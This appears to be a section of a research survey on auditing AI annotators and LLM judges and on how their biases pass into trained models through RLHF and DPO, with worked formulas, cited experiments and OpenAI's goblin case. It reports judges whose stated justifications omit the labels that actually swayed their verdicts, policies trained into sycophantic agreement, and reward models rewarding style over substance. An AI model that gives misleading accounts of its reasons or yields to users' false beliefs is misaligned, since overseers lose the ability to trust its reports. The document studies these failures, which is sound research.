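*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found errors of this kind in rubric scoring. Every LLM judge's scores differed from the human scores in the same direction on criteria whose meaning seemed to depend on conventions the human raters knew. The study could not establish whether the cause was a literal reading of the rubric, shared training or a reluctance to give top scores.

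Choosing an auditing model from a different developer therefore helps only with biases that differ between developers. For biases they share, the auditor needs word counts, answer keys, human votes, or experiments whose correct result is known in advance.

### Planting a known principle

*Inverse Constitutional AI* tested its method on tiny synthetic datasets with planted rules and few competing preferences. A harder test is to plant a rule in the annotator being audited. One person adds a sentence to the annotator's prompt, such as "prefer the response that ends with a question", and has it relabel a few thousand real pairs. A second person, who doesn't know the rule, runs the audit. If the audit misses the planted rule, its failure to find other rules is only weak evidence that they are absent.

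The second person should also audit a set of labels collected with the original prompt, without knowing which set is which. Any "new" principle they find in that set is a false alarm.

The planted rule should vary in strength. Suppose 400 of 2,000 pairs contain exactly one response that ends with a question, and such responses normally win half the time. If the rule raises their win rate to 70%, wins exceed losses by 160, which is eight standard deviations above zero. If it raises the rate to 55%, the difference is only 40, or two standard deviations, and the principle could easily be missed among 40 candidates. Repeating the test at several strengths would show the weakest preference that the audit can reliably detect.

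I suggest also planting a rule that the auditing model would follow anyway, such as a preference for structured answers, because real AI labels will mostly match that model's own preferences. Even then, the test probably overstates how well the audit finds habits learned in training, since an annotator may apply a written instruction more cleanly than a learned habit.

### Changing the instructions

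An auditor can also use the inferred principles to predict the effect of a new instruction. Suppose a regression gives the longer response an advantage of 1.0 in log-odds, and in one pair the shorter response leads by 0.4 on everything else. The longer one should win with a probability of 65%. If the auditor tells the annotator to ignore length, and it complies, the probability should drop to 40%. The auditor can repeat this for every pair to predict which labels will change. An explanation based on detail instead of length would predict different changes, so the auditor can check which explanation better fits the new labels.

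But almost any change to a prompt can change the labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges. When the models marked answers as right or wrong, more detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, although accuracy rarely changed. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their definitions. After conversion back to the original scale, the new scores differed from the original scores by more than repeated runs differed from each other. The auditor therefore needs a placebo, such as a reworded prompt with the same meaning, and should count only changes larger than those the placebo causes.

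A successful forecast strongly supports the account, but a failed one is harder to interpret because research on written criteria suggests that the annotator may be unable to follow the instruction.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had four judges compare responses on five criteria and then give an overall verdict, without telling them how to weigh the criteria. Across the models under evaluation, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The researchers then introduced faults into one model's responses and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96% and extreme brevity by 63%, while a factual error cut it by only 13%.

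The sarcastic version changed the tone of the whole response, while the incorrect version changed only one important fact, and the judge may not have detected that error. A fairer comparison would vary the number of errors and include only facts that the judge has been shown to get right. Even so, a developer whose rubric lists correctness would want to know that the judge penalises a wrong fact so little.

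The correlation of 0.999 also describes averages, which are misleading here. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined individual verdicts in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* draws on their results when it reports that a judge's own criterion scores explain between 0.10 and 0.74 of the variance. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning raised this share only from about 0.1 to 0.29. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 0.74 to almost 1 once the researchers had combined its verdicts into one rating per model, so an auditor should check adherence label by label.

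A high score on this measure doesn't prove that a judge followed the rubric, either. Most of the criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 with one another, and the judges gave all their scores in a single answer, so they could have formed one overall impression and scored each criterion to match. The judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. The models that Pan and colleagues tested with reasoning did much better, at least where the instructions covered conflicts.

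### Predicting choices on edited pairs

Edited pairs can distinguish between explanations that fit the existing labels equally well. In the *JudgeProfile* pair, the winning response was warmer, more detailed and wordier. The table shows what a preference for only one of these traits would predict for three edited versions of a response. The warmer version keeps the original length, the detailed version adds facts, and the padded version adds only words.

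| Comparison | If warmth decides | If detail decides | If length decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmer or original | Warmer | No preference | No preference |
| Detailed or original | No preference | Detailed | Detailed |
| Padded or original | No preference | No preference | Padded |
| Warmer or padded | Warmer | No preference | Padded |

The "padded or original" row can separate detail from length, unlike the "detailed or original" row. If a rule decides 80% of the choices in a row, 20 independent pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The auditor should write down the predictions before collecting labels. The test should also include comparisons for which the account predicts no preference, because an account that is right only about which edits change the verdict may be describing an annotator that reacts to any edit.

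This test shows that the annotator responds to warmth, but not how many of the existing labels depended on it. The auditor has to edit the original pairs to estimate that. Suppose the warmer response won in 200 of them. If a model rewrites each winner in a neutral tone, 58 verdicts change, and if it rewrites them but keeps their warmth, 20 change. Warmth was then necessary for roughly 38 of the 200 labels, or 19%.

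That figure can still understate the role of warmth, because a response that is both warmer and more detailed may keep winning after it loses either advantage. Removing both advantages from some responses would show how often this happens.

### Comparing with the annotator's stated reasons

Many annotators write a short justification with each verdict, but evidence suggests that these justifications are not a reliable guide to the principles applied. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They attached labels to the responses, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

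On the factual questions, moving the 2025 label from one response to the other changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points, yet its justifications never mentioned the date. On the creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku's choices moved by 71 points, and its justifications never mentioned the date either. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their justifications on factual questions, but in only 0% and 5% on creative texts, where their choices still moved by about 30 points. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that justifications never mentioned the labels.

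The prompt asked for concise reasons, so a judge could fairly leave out a minor factor. But if the date decided about 30% of GPT-4o's verdicts, a judge that mentioned it only when it mattered would have done so in about 30% of its justifications. (A recent date can also be a sensible reason to trust a factual answer, which makes the silence odder.)

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, examined cases in which the verdict stayed the same but the explanation changed. Their judges compared a summary by a language model with one by an older extraction method. The summaries carried true source labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge. The explanations shifted substantially towards the labels. A model words its reasons differently from run to run, so this shift should be compared with the variation across repeated unlabelled runs. Even so, if the explanation changes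 with the label and the verdict doesn't, the explanation is an unreliable guide to what decided the verdict.

The problem shrank when the judge had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, before stating a preference. The judge could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base its scores on them. Like other changes to an annotator's configuration, this is promising for new labels but can't reveal the reasons behind old ones.

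Asking an annotator about its general habits looks even less useful. In Contreras's study, the models' descriptions of their own behaviour correlated with human ratings of that behaviour at 0.09 on average. The questions covered only how the models write, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to describe how they judge more accurately.

Stated reasons are still an easy source of hypotheses. If an annotator's explanations often mention clear structure, the auditor can remove the headings and lists from the winning responses in those cases and run the comparisons again. If those responses win just as often, structure wasn't necessary for the verdicts. Adding the same formatting to the losing responses then shows whether structure is enough to reverse them.

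## How length and style biases pass to the trained model

An annotator's bias can be larger in the trained model than it was in the labels. Suppose an annotator picks the response with bold text in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. Training converts that rate into a reward and then pushes the model towards high-reward responses. How far it pushes depends on settings unrelated to the annotator, so the trained model may use bold text more than 60% of the time.

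### Why a small bias can grow

A style that wins 60% of otherwise equal pairs has odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the style a reward advantage $c$ of ln 1.5, about 0.405 points.

In RLHF, the policy maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times its distance from the starting model, which researchers measure with a quantity called the KL divergence. This problem has an exact solution:

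$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. For two responses that differ only in the style, everything cancels except the style's own advantage:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{with style})}{\pi(\text{without})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{with style})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{without})}\times e^{c/\beta}$$

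Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, derive the same factor for DPO, which aims at the same optimum.

Suppose the starting model uses the style in 20% of its responses, or odds of 0.25. With $\beta=1$ the factor is 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the share to 27%. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the share rises to 94%. The table gives the share at the optimum for other win rates, from the same 20% start.

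| Win rate in otherwise equal pairs | Reward advantage | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 0.080 | 21% | 23% | 36% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 70% | 0.847 | 37% | 58% | over 99% |

Several of the experiments described below used a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the last column is the realistic one. A policy that started at 50% would match the annotator's 60% only if $\beta$ were 1, and any smaller $\beta$ would push it above 60%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse.

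The 52% win rate in the first row is the most worrying case for an auditor. At $\beta=0.1$, a preference this small could nearly double how often the model uses the style, yet detecting it takes about 4,900 covered pairs, more than many audits have.

### What the calculation assumes

The win rate has to come from pairs that differ only in the trait being measured, so edited pairs are a better source than ordinary labels.

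The calculation also assumes that responses with the style are otherwise as good as those without it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) drop this assumption in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but part of their proof applies to any trait. The optimal policy shows a trait more often than the starting model exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among responses with the trait than among those without it. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) If $\beta$ is large, this depends on which group has the higher average reward. If $\beta$ is small, a few responses with very high rewards can determine which average is higher, so a style could become more common because the top-scoring responses happen to have it, even if it lowers the reward on average.

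A style can win most pairs overall and still receive a lower reward on average, because the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds. Suppose the styled response has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, and a 1% chance in the tenth, where the style is badly out of place. It wins 54% of all pairs, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so a reward model that fits the labels will score it slightly lower than the alternative on average. This is another reason to analyse each type of request separately.

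Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

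The reward scale matters as much as $\beta$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. If a developer divides the rewards by 3 and trains with $\beta=0.1$, the effect is the same as training with $\beta=0.3$ on the original rewards, and the style in the first example would reach 49% instead of 94%. An auditor who wants to forecast the effect of a bias therefore needs to know how the developer normalised the rewards.

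Multiplying the odds of a style by a large factor still leaves it rare if the starting model almost never uses it. A factor of 58 raises a share of 0.01% to only 0.6%, and a short training run might never sample the style.

Finally, the formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, and real training stops earlier.

### Experiments with planted preferences

Ferrara and colleagues measured how much of a bias real training passes on, using labels whose bias they had set. They signed UltraFeedback responses with first names that signal a woman or a man and a black or a white person. Sixty simulated annotators then labelled 7,177 pairs, partly by quality and partly by a preference for certain names. When the two responses had the same text, the version with the woman's name won 72% of the time and the version with the black-coded name 67%. The starting model signed with each kind of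 name about equally often.

With $\beta=0.1$, the formula predicts shares above 99.9% for both women's names and black-coded names. After 1,000 steps of DPO, a 0.5-billion-parameter model signed with a woman's name 96% of the time and with a black-coded name 99% of the time, and the figures for an 8-billion-parameter model were almost the same. Small gaps between percentages near 100 can be large in log-odds, and by that measure the smaller model moved only 3.3 of the predicted 9.5 for women's names and 4.6 of the predicted 7 for black-coded names. The weaker preference also produced the larger shift, which the formula doesn't explain. The formula is good at predicting the direction of a change and the risk of an extreme result, but poor at predicting which of two biases will grow more.

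One of the three groups of simulated annotators slightly disfavored black-coded names. The trained model still used those names 99% of the time, because it has no information about which annotator will judge it and can only follow the pooled preference. If the labels came from several AI annotators, the model would likewise follow a tendency that most of them shared.

A second experiment shows that training can exaggerate a style far beyond anything in the data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which the preferred response had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 such sections per response. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered that number to 4.4, closer to the three sections it was imitating. DPO on the pairs raised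 it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

Two controls rule out a general effect of DPO. Reversing the labels reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with three sections on each side left it at 6.1. The result is extreme because the labels were perfectly consistent, so no finite reward advantage could fully account for them. A real annotator would sometimes prefer two sections to three. An audit finding such as "prefers slightly more headings" can still predict the direction in which the policy will move, but the labels contain little information about how far it will go.

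A bias also doesn't have to appear in many pairs to pass to the trained model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair containing bold text from a version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs in which a response with bold text beat the same response without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model trained on it preferred the bold version in 88% of test pairs, up from 57.5%. The same proportion of pairs with lists raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

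This makes sense under Bradley-Terry, because only pairs that differ in a trait provide evidence about its reward. If there are few such pairs but their labels all agree, no other pairs offset them. Strength, which multiplies kappa by coverage, is therefore a reasonable summary of how much of the labels a trait explains, but it can understate the danger of a rare trait.

### Training on human labels

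Most of the early evidence on length comes from human labels. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They used three datasets: human choices between answers from the WebGPT project, upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations called RLCD, in which the prompt that produced each response determined the label. Outputs became longer on all three, and on WebGPT their average length more than doubled, from 100 tokens to 230. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

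Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards of outputs of similar length from before and after training to find out how much of the gain in reward came from longer outputs. Among outputs of similar length, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where the outputs were already near the length limit and had less room to grow.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with ordinary PPO. This shows that a reward model trained on people's choices had added little that these annotators could detect beyond a preference for length. The annotators were language models that may have liked long answers themselves, so the result doesn't show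 that users would have been equally pleased with both models.

Some of the amplification happened before any policy training. The labels favoured longer responses only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Length is easier for a model to learn than the qualities that people weigh against it. The derivation above omits this step because it assumes the reward model fits the annotator's preferences exactly.

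More recent results on human labels are weaker and depend on the trait. Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on the human judgments in MultiPref. People chose the longer response 73% of the time when it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and they chose the response with Markdown about as often when only one response used it. DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens and the larger model's by 68, but it raised the share of answers with Markdown only from 58.3% to 61.8% in the small model and from 56.0% to 56.7% in the larger one. Both Markdown increases are smaller than the variation between training runs. This suggests that the strength of a preference in the labels does not alone determine how much the trained model changes.

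There are at least two possible reasons. The responses differed in length by the required margin in 59% of the judgments but in Markdown in only 26%, so a short training run had fewer examples of Markdown differences to learn from. The researchers also adjusted the Markdown rate for length, so it excludes any formatting that came with the longer answers.

The preference had still entered the model, though its outputs didn't show it. DPO's implicit score for each response predicted people's choices more accurately in pairs that differed in Markdown than in pairs that didn't, by 6.6 percentage points in the small model. A developer who counted headings in the outputs would have found no problem, but the preference might have appeared after further training or with different prompts.

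### Training on AI labels

The evidence on AI labels is less direct, because in most experiments a reward model stands between the language model that judged the responses and the policy. Zhang and colleagues are a partial exception, since GPT-4's scores provided most of their reward model's training data. They had Llama-3-8B write five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with DPO. Llama-3-8B already used bold text and lists often, and it used both more after training. This happened even when they had removed every pair containing these formats from the reward model's training data, though the planted pairs made the effect stronger.

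*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports similar changes in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. After DPO on labels from an uncorrected reward model, their answers had more words, bold text and paragraph breaks. The evidence is a set of example responses, so it doesn't measure the size of the problem.

Two studies from 2026 used modern reward models and found small or mixed changes in length. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two recent models for 1,000 steps with a Skywork V2 reward model, whose training labels came partly from language models. Outputs grew by about 10%. The rewards passed through a function that flattens high scores, which limits what a policy can gain by pushing one feature to an extreme. Quality scores also rose substantially, so some of the extra length may have been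 useful.

The table compares average output lengths before and after training.

| Study | Source of the preferences | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singhal and colleagues | Human choices (WebGPT) | 100 | 230 | +130% |
| Singhal and colleagues | Human upvotes (Stack Exchange) | 203 | 257 | +27% |
| Singhal and colleagues | Synthetic pairs (RLCD) | 59 | 94 | +59% |
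| Ferrara and colleagues, 0.5B model | Human choices (MultiPref) | 289 | 385 | +33% |
| Ferrara and colleagues, 8B model | Human choices (MultiPref) | 310 | 378 | +22% |
| Weng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Reward model trained partly on AI labels | 3,792 | 4,207 | +11% |
| Weng and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash | Reward model trained partly on AI labels | 6,571 | 7,199 | +10% |

These results suggest that preference training does not always produce the large length increases seen in 2023. They do not prove that AI labels cause less lengthening than human labels, because the last two rows include the models' reasoning as well as their answers, and the studies differ in base model, algorithm and length of training.

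The second study, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), shows how much the training prompts affect response length. Its base model averaged 668 tokens on AlpacaEval. After reinforcement learning with a reward model, the average was 400 tokens when the training prompts were mathematics problems, 665 when they mixed mathematics with chat, and 729 when they were all chat. Only the all-chat prompts increased the average, by 9%.

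Tone provides another null result. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a Skywork V2 reward model and a $\beta$ of only 0.02, which multiplies any reward advantage by 50 in the exponent. When trained without a length penalty, the model expressed no more confidence than before. This is surprising because Fein and colleagues had found that reward models, including some from the same series, give lower scores to answers that begin by admitting uncertainty. Perhaps the starting model hedged too rarely for the preference to matter. A bias that is clear on edited pairs therefore won't necessarily appear in the policy.

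The direction of any change also depends on the annotator. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, so training on Gemini's labels could make a model's answers longer and training on Claude's could make them shorter. MultiPref would allow a cleaner comparison of human and AI labels than any of these experiments, because people and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs. Researchers could train two copies of one model, one on each set of labels, so that only the annotator differed.

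### Style features in preference training on UltraFeedback

Counting words and headings measures only what a researcher thought to count. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activity instead. They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used sparse autoencoders to express the activity in one layer as a set of readable features. They then added a small network, the adapter, that could only strengthen or weaken these features. After training the adapter on UltraFeedback preferences with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, they examined which features it had changed.

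A language model sorted the features into categories based on their descriptions. "Style" included Markdown, lists and punctuation, while "alignment" covered ethics, safety and honesty. In the smaller model, style features made up 19% of the active features before training, and the adapter raised that share by 155%. In the larger model, the share started at 12% and rose by 256%. The share of alignment features fell by 44% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one.

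The researchers switched off the adapter's effect on one category at a time to see which changes mattered. Each time, they measured the training loss, which is lower when the model fits the preferences better.

| Model | Loss before training | With the adapter | Style changes switched off | Alignment changes switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.99 | 2.58 | 5.12 | 2.63 |
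| Gemma 2 9B | 6.09 | 2.46 | 3.21 | 2.67 |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter learned to treat presentation as a stand-in for quality. The results for the smaller model support this well, since more than half of the improvement disappears without the style changes, while the alignment changes hardly matter.

The larger model is a weaker case because other features could mostly replace the style features that training used. When the researchers trained a new adapter without access to style features, its loss fell to 2.62, nearly as low as the original's 2.46. In the smaller model, the new adapter's loss fell only to 3.90.

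The adapters also damaged the models. On AlpacaEval, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, so its adapter may have learned something different from what ordinary training teaches a model that still writes well. Length didn't change consistently, since the average response got shorter in the smaller model and longer in the larger one.

UltraFeedback's original scores came from GPT-4, but this version used scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. Zhang and colleagues found that ArmoRM scored bold text higher in 98% of pairs that were otherwise identical. The adapter's style bias could therefore come from ArmoRM rather than GPT-4, and an audit of GPT-4's scores alone would miss that source.

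### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small stylistic preference spread through its deployed models, which began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Each mention was harmless, and no evaluation flagged the change. OpenAI investigated only because users complained that the model had become overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included.

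The cause emerged after GPT-5.4, when the habit grew again. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, one of which, Nerdy, called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. A general trend in language would have been spread more evenly.

The Nerdy instructions could explain part of this, but not why the word became more common with each new model. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't, and looked at how each reward signal had scored the two groups. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

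Comparing outputs for the same task is a strong design because it removes differences between prompts, but it is weaker than comparing a response with an edited copy of itself. A response that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways, and that playfulness, rather than the word, may have raised its reward. OpenAI says that training rewarded a playful style and that some of the rewarded examples happened to contain the word, which fits this interpretation. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral noun in each output and scoring it again would show whether the word itself raised the reward.

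OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit had spread to other responses, it tracked mentions during training with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the reward had changed how the model wrote in general.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used "goblin" and "gremlin" less. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with both words. A wider search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

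This case shows that an unintended preference in a reward meant for a small fraction of responses can change a widely used model. It also shows that developers can trace the change if they keep the outputs and scores from training. It isn't evidence about AI annotators in particular, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a language model, a trained reward model or something simpler.

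### When outputs return as training data

GPT-5.5's goblins had a second route into the model through reused outputs. Developers often use a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples or as candidates for new preference pairs. If training has made a habit more common, those outputs contain more of it, and the next model starts with a higher rate of it.

By the earlier formula, the bias compounds if each round of training starts from the previous round's model and uses the same biased labels. After $k$ rounds, the odds of the style have been multiplied by $e^{kc/\beta}$, the same as in a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. With the 60% annotator and a gentle $\beta$ of 1, the style's share goes from 20% to 27%, then 36%, 46%, 56% and 65%, in steps small enough that no single round looks alarming.

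Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred responses produces a slower version of the same loop. If 20% of responses have the style, both responses in a pair will have it 4% of the time, and exactly one will have it 32% of the time. If the annotator picks the styled response in 60% of those mixed pairs, about 23% of the winners will have the style. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would start the next round using the style in about 23% of its responses.

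Zhang and colleagues compared DPO on one large batch of responses with a version that trains in three rounds, each on new responses from the current model, and updates the reference model between rounds. With the same total number of prompts, the three-round version produced considerably more bold text and lists. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the model was already about as biased as the one trained on a single batch of 60,000. More data of the same kind had therefore added little bias, while new responses from the updated model kept increasing it. PPO, which also trains on the model's current outputs, increased the bias more than single-batch DPO did.

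The loop also makes the bias harder to find. Labels can reveal a preference for a style only when the two responses in a pair differ in it. If the model uses a style in 20% of its responses, two independent responses will differ in it 32% of the time. At 94%, they differ only 11% of the time, and at 99%, only 2%. An auditor who receives only the latest dataset may find that almost every response has the same headings and conclude that the annotator has no measurable preference about them. Earlier rounds of data would reveal the preference, as would pairs edited to remove the headings from one response.

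## Whether the trained model takes on the annotator's own traits and values

Counting headings is enough to show that a policy has picked up its annotator's taste for them. It is harder to tell whether the policy also gives in to users, refuses requests or takes sides on political questions as readily as its annotator does. A policy could come to share these traits because the annotator preferred responses like those it would write itself, or because the annotator also wrote some of the responses. A reward model can also add preferences from its own pretraining, which an auditor could mistake for the annotator's.

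### When the annotator also wrote the responses

Developers often use the same model to write training data and to judge the model trained on it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, showed that this can inflate the trained model's scores. They define preference leakage as a judge's bias toward models trained on text from the judge or a related model. The judge and the data generator count as related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same model family.

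In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training so that the copies would not already have another chat model's style. The three large models then judged the trained models against each other on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

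On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred the Mistral model trained on its own answers to the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. Gemini preferred the same model in only 36.8%. The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's support for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' support, as a percentage of that average. If $d$ is the gap between the judges, $A$ is their average win rate for one of the students, and there are no ties, the score simplifies to

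$$\text{score}=\frac{d}{4A(1-A)}$$

When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap. Here a gap of 18.3 points gives a score of 18.4%.

The table shows scores for Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
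| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The effect doesn't always occur. The average score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama have similar style preferences.

These results are mainly about evaluation. The score compares two judges, so it can't show which of them is unfair or whether the students share any of their generator's values. The students did keep recognisable traits, since a small classifier could tell which of the three generators had trained a student from 82.4% of its responses, although the judges could not reliably recognise their own students. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%,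 and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was also smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The judges were therefore rewarding style and formatting to a large extent. A developer who trains on GPT-4o's text should have an unrelated model evaluate the result, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the trained model has adopted GPT-4o's opinions.

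Responses can also pass on traits other than manner, even when none of them displays the trait. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model switches from a correct factual answer to a wrong one when the user objects. DPO raised this rate in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model from 12% to 32%. Yet a search of the roughly 260,000 training pairs found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in.

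Most of the increase came from the pairs with no annotator, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model gives way to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A policy trained on these pairs alone gave way 35% of the time, and one trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave way 0.6% of the time. The researchers also trained 15 policies on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the policies' rates. Larger models tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so some of this correlation may come from the difference in quality.

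The other half of the Olmo 3 data, in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half the effect of the full dataset. In Tülu 3, where a GPT judge labelled all the pairs, DPO slightly reduced the rate. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. In these experiments, the rate depended heavily on which models wrote the winning and losing responses, and an annotator influences this whenever it favours one model's responses.

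An auditor can estimate the risk by measuring each writer's rate of a trait and averaging the rates over the winning and losing responses. Suppose the annotator's model family gives in to users 40% of the time and the other writers do so 10% of the time. If the family wrote 30% of the winning responses and 10% of the losing ones, the averages are 19% and 13%. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.38, compared with 3.1 for the two Qwen models. Moderate family preference should therefore have a much weaker effect than a pipeline that always prefers one model. The auditor needs a record of who wrote each response to make this estimate.

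### Preferences from the reward model's pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and training on preference pairs doesn't erase everything it learned before. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of two groups of words from a list that psychologists validated. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

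Across 27 questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed across 27 questions about the worst thing, so the models weren't just scoring some words higher regardless of the question. The difference was moderate, and both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

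The same difference appears in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assign to these words, before any instruction training. To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical pairs with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. On another dataset, the two models came close together after roughly 100,000 pairs, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both. This is probably because preference pairs rarely test these values, so the labels change little of what the model learned in pretraining.

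The study trained only reward models, and nearly all of its evidence comes from one-word answers, so it doesn't show how much of the difference would reach a policy that writes full responses. To separate preferences inherited from the base model from the annotator's, an auditor can train reward models from two unrelated base models on the same labels and score the same edited pairs with both. A preference that appears in only one reward model probably came from its base model. DPO has no separate reward model to inherit preferences from, but the policy still has preferences from its own pretraining.

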